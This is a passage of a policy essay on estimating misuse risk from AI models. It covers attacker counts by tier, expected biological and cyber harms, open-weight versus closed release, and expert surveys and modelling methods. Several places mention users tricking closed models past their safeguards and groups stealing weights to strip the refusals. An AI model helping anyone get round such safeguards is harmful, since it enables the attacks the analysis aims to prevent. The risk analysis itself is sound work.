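OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". Righetti concludes that the model in this scenario would qualify. An increase of 12,000 deaths meets the first condition, but $100 billion falls slightly short of the second, and if willingness to attack were a tenth as high, the case would be weak on both. The comparison also treats an average as a single event. Righetti's scenario has about a 1% chance of an epidemic each year, so about 99 years out of 100 would have no epidemic deaths.

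Even if the inputs are correct, the total depends on whether one reports the median or the mean. The 2,000 and 14,000 are medians from the simulation, but the formula for expected harm uses means. If the results are roughly log-normal, the means are about four times as high, and the model would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

An error in only one group also changes the ratio. The table below multiplies the values in Righetti's summary to get the yearly chance of an attack by someone able to make a virus. The summary's values are slightly higher than those behind the earlier figure of 0.77%.

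| Group | Without AI | With AI | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology doctorates | 0.60% | 1.21% | 10% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.20% | 4.36% | 69% |
| Everyone else | 0.07% | 1.32% | 21% |
| All | 0.9% | 6.9% | |

With these values the risk rises about 8-fold. If people with doctorates are ten times less willing than Righetti assumes, the risk rises about 18-fold, because they account for most of the risk without AI but little of the risk with it. A developer that looked only at this ratio would think the model more than twice as dangerous, even though the number of extra attacks it causes falls by 9%.

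The graduates' willingness matters far more for a release decision. Dividing it by ten lowers the ratio to about 4 and cuts the extra risk by more than 60%. Most of the baseline risk comes from people with doctorates, so an analyst who studied only the baseline would put the most effort into the wrong group.

Righetti also assumes that AI makes graduates and everyone else twice as willing to try. The evidence for this doubling is thin, but the doubling accounts for almost half of the extra risk because increases in willingness and success compound, as Righetti's sensitivity tests show. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10%, the only one of these changes that a laboratory trial measures, keeps the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising their willingness to one per million keeps it below 33,000, but doing both takes it above 100,000.

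### What opening the weights adds

These figures compare a world with the model to a world without it. A developer that has already built the model usually wants to compare open weights with access through its own servers, and for that it needs two more numbers for each tier. One is the share of attackers whom the safeguards on a closed version would stop. The other is the share of those who couldn't get an equivalent model elsewhere. Multiplying both by the increase in risk gives the part that comes from opening the weights. In this example, the increases come from the table above and the two shares are invented:

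| Group | Increase due to AI, percentage points | Stopped by safeguards | Of those, no equivalent elsewhere | Added by open weights, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology doctorates | 0.60 | 50% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 4.16 | 60% | 80% | 2.00 |
| Everyone else | 1.25 | 90% | 80% | 0.90 |
| All | about 6 | | | about 3 |

Opening the weights accounts for half of the increase here, but it would account for less than a tenth if safeguards stopped only 10% of each group.

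Murray and colleagues consider adding the first share to their cyber models, as the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI model. They leave it out because users can still trick even the best closed models into helping them. Assuming that every attacker has full access is cautious when estimating total risk, but it also means that releasing a closed model's weights adds no estimated risk. Their results therefore can't show whether open or closed release is safer.

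The share of attackers with no equivalent model elsewhere changes quickly. Halstead and Righetti put open models about six months behind the best closed ones, and suggest that developers setting capability thresholds for misuse count harm only over the first 6 to 12 months. They also cite estimates that each year algorithms become 2 to 6 times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computing. At those rates, matching a $100 million model would cost between $6 million and $31 million a year later. If someone else would release an equivalent model after six months, the developer that releases first is responsible for half a year of extra harm, or about 6,000 deaths in Righetti's scenario.

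This argument is weak because every developer can use it. If two companies are about to release similar models, each can say that the other's model would have been available anyway and conclude that its own release does almost no harm. An American developer that wants to know what attackers could use instead also has to predict what Chinese companies will release. The policy group Aspen Digital reports that six of the seven best open models in early July 2026 were Chinese, and describes the gap between open models and closed ones such as Claude Mythos as narrow.

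An undercount also does more damage after an open release because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall the weights. This is a reason to give the upper end of the range more influence over a decision about open weights than over one about a hosted model.

### Open release, safeguards and a head start

In the first wave of the worm survey, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to compare three policies for a model that enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build elite exploits:

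- **Open release.** Anyone can download the weights, and the model has no safeguards.
- **Closed access with safeguards.** The model refuses dangerous requests. Five testers can't find a general way around the refusals in a week, but ten testers can in two months.
- **Early access for defenders.** Four large software companies and three vetted groups of security testers get the model without restrictions. The public version has safeguards for four months, after which anyone can download the weights.

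The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage would be less likely under each alternative than under open release. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be small. The survey doesn't show which alternative is better, and Halstead and Righetti don't recommend one.

The respondents mostly reasoned by attacker tier. They expected safeguards to stop hobbyists and individual professionals (OC1 and OC2) but not more capable attackers. Several feared that a capable group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to everyone else, which would give the lower tiers the capability after all. Others doubted that companies could tell attackers from legitimate security researchers.

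The choice of policy therefore depends on the count. Suppose safeguards stop 80% of the harm that individuals would cause but only 10% of the harm from groups and states. If individuals account for 90% of the extra harm, closed access prevents 73% of the total. If individuals account for 20%, closed access prevents 24%. Halstead and Righetti, the experts and the superforecasters disagreed substantially about which tiers would cause the damage, so people who agree on how well safeguards work could still disagree about whether they are worth having.

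Respondents often said that four months of early access might be too short, because defenders have many systems to protect and may find more flaws than they can fix. Some argued that the later open release would cancel the benefit. Some evidence suggests that the last step, installing a fix, can be quick. After attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, owners updated 80% of servers within 10 days and more than 92% within 23. But they were responding to attacks already under way, and those figures don't include the time needed to find a flaw and write the fix.

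One company's decision to keep its model closed would reduce the risk by less than the survey's estimates suggest. For the closed-access scenario, respondents had to assume that no open model anywhere was better than the best ones of August 2024, which was already out of date when they answered. They were therefore comparing a world in which every developer releases its models with one in which none does.

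### Whether to use the numbers at all

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the figures can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to tackle first. Using the figures this way is sound when the errors affect every option equally. But an error in one tier can distort a relative result more than an absolute one, as the biological example shows, so relative figures need checking too.

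The reader who challenged SaferAI's multiplication of separate factors also objects to how it handles disagreement. SaferAI says that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The reader replies that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total damage, they must disagree about how the answers combine. Asking only the narrow questions hides that disagreement, because the organisers choose how to combine the answers. The reader thinks experts asked for the total can also allow for government intervention and entirely new kinds of attack, even if their reasoning is harder to audit.

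SaferAI answers that narrow questions separate real disagreement from misunderstandings about the scenario and, unlike a single total, show where the risk comes from. It cites research from 1988 to 1996 in which narrow questions produced better estimates, but concedes that the studies are old and may not apply to its kind of model. SaferAI could link factors in the model, for example so that attempts rise with profits, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link.

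The worm survey gives some evidence on both sides. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents directly for the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, and separately for the chances of different amounts of total damage. The first answers imply a baseline of about $2.4 billion a year for the median expert and $1 billion for the median superforecaster, roughly in line with history. The second answers imply $15 billion and $10 billion, which Halstead and Righetti reject as implausible. The totals cover more attacks, but that explains little of the gap because the largest worms should cause most of the damage. The wording of a direct question can therefore change the answer by a factor of six to ten.

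Righetti tried to combine the two approaches. The reviewers estimated each factor, saw the result the model calculated from their estimates, and then gave an overall judgement that could differ from it. Several changed the result, but the group medians before and after these changes were close. This is weak evidence that the model captures what the reviewers believe, because they had seen its output before giving their final judgement.

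The critic's view is more convincing when the experts can examine the model, because two benchmark scores leave out most of what they could learn from using it. The structured approach is better at exposing mistakes, such as confusing crews with people in the ransomware count. The two methods fail in different ways, so a large gap between their results would be useful to know about before a release.

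### Bounds, scenarios, networks and capability rules

A developer can avoid choosing a single count by setting a limit on expected deaths and checking which estimates fall within it. Suppose the limit is 1,000 extra expected deaths a year. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 would have to be at least 12 times too high for release to be acceptable. For graduates, the attempt rate in the appendix to Righetti's report is 30 times lower than the one in the main text, and lowering every group's rate by that factor gives about 400 deaths. The two rates lead to opposite decisions, so more research on willingness would be worth funding. If the limit were 100 deaths, both rates would rule out release, and the developer wouldn't need to choose between them.

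Scenario tests apply the same idea to several inputs at once. An analyst might try a world with few willing graduates, one with many, and one in which attackers already have a good open model. If the best policy is the same in all three, the exact count doesn't matter. The Frontier Model Forum recommends related exercises, such as workshops that trace how new capabilities could lead to an attack. Because scenarios have no probabilities attached, a vivid catastrophe can get as much attention as a common crime.

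A third option, from the University of California, Berkeley, is to use Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose this approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They argue that such a network can combine test results with evidence about attackers, and that analysts can update it as new information arrives. They illustrate the approach with phishing but don't propose a final threshold.

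Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance to the view that many people want to attempt an attack, then learns of a cluster of plots that is five times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong. Updating raises the chance to about 36% and changes every estimate that depends on it. This is an improvement on a fixed count, but someone still has to estimate the 10% and the factor of five. Murray and colleagues already use a Bayesian network, and they still had to guess the number of crews. A network could include a link from the chance of success to the number of attempts, but someone would have to estimate its strength, which is the exponent e in the earlier formula.

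Most developers use rules based on capability alone, which give a quick answer and are easier to apply than limits on risk. Jackson and colleagues object that many of these rules rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little evidence behind them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that terms such as "significant" and "meaningful" are part of the reason developers are left to decide for themselves where to set the limit.

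A capability rule also depends on the count, because any threshold makes sense only for some number of attackers. Righetti's threshold is ten more successful graduates in every hundred. If graduates were ten times less willing to attack, a model would have to help nearly all of them succeed before they caused the same harm. One sensible compromise is to use counts to choose the threshold, test models against it, and move it when the counts change.

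### What developers and governments have published

No developer or government seems to have published a count of attackers by tier as part of a decision to release a model's weights. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes closest to needing one, since it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it doesn't estimate the number of attackers or attempts.

Governments have also mostly used words rather than numbers. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warns that open weights could let "a wider range of actors," including malicious ones, use and extend a model's capabilities, but it doesn't estimate how many actors.

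Developers may have better private figures. Righetti has since moved from GovAI to OpenAI, where he leads threat modeling. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details about particular viruses or police methods could help an attacker. Counts of graduates and ranges for how often they might attempt an attack are much less sensitive, and GovAI has already published its own.
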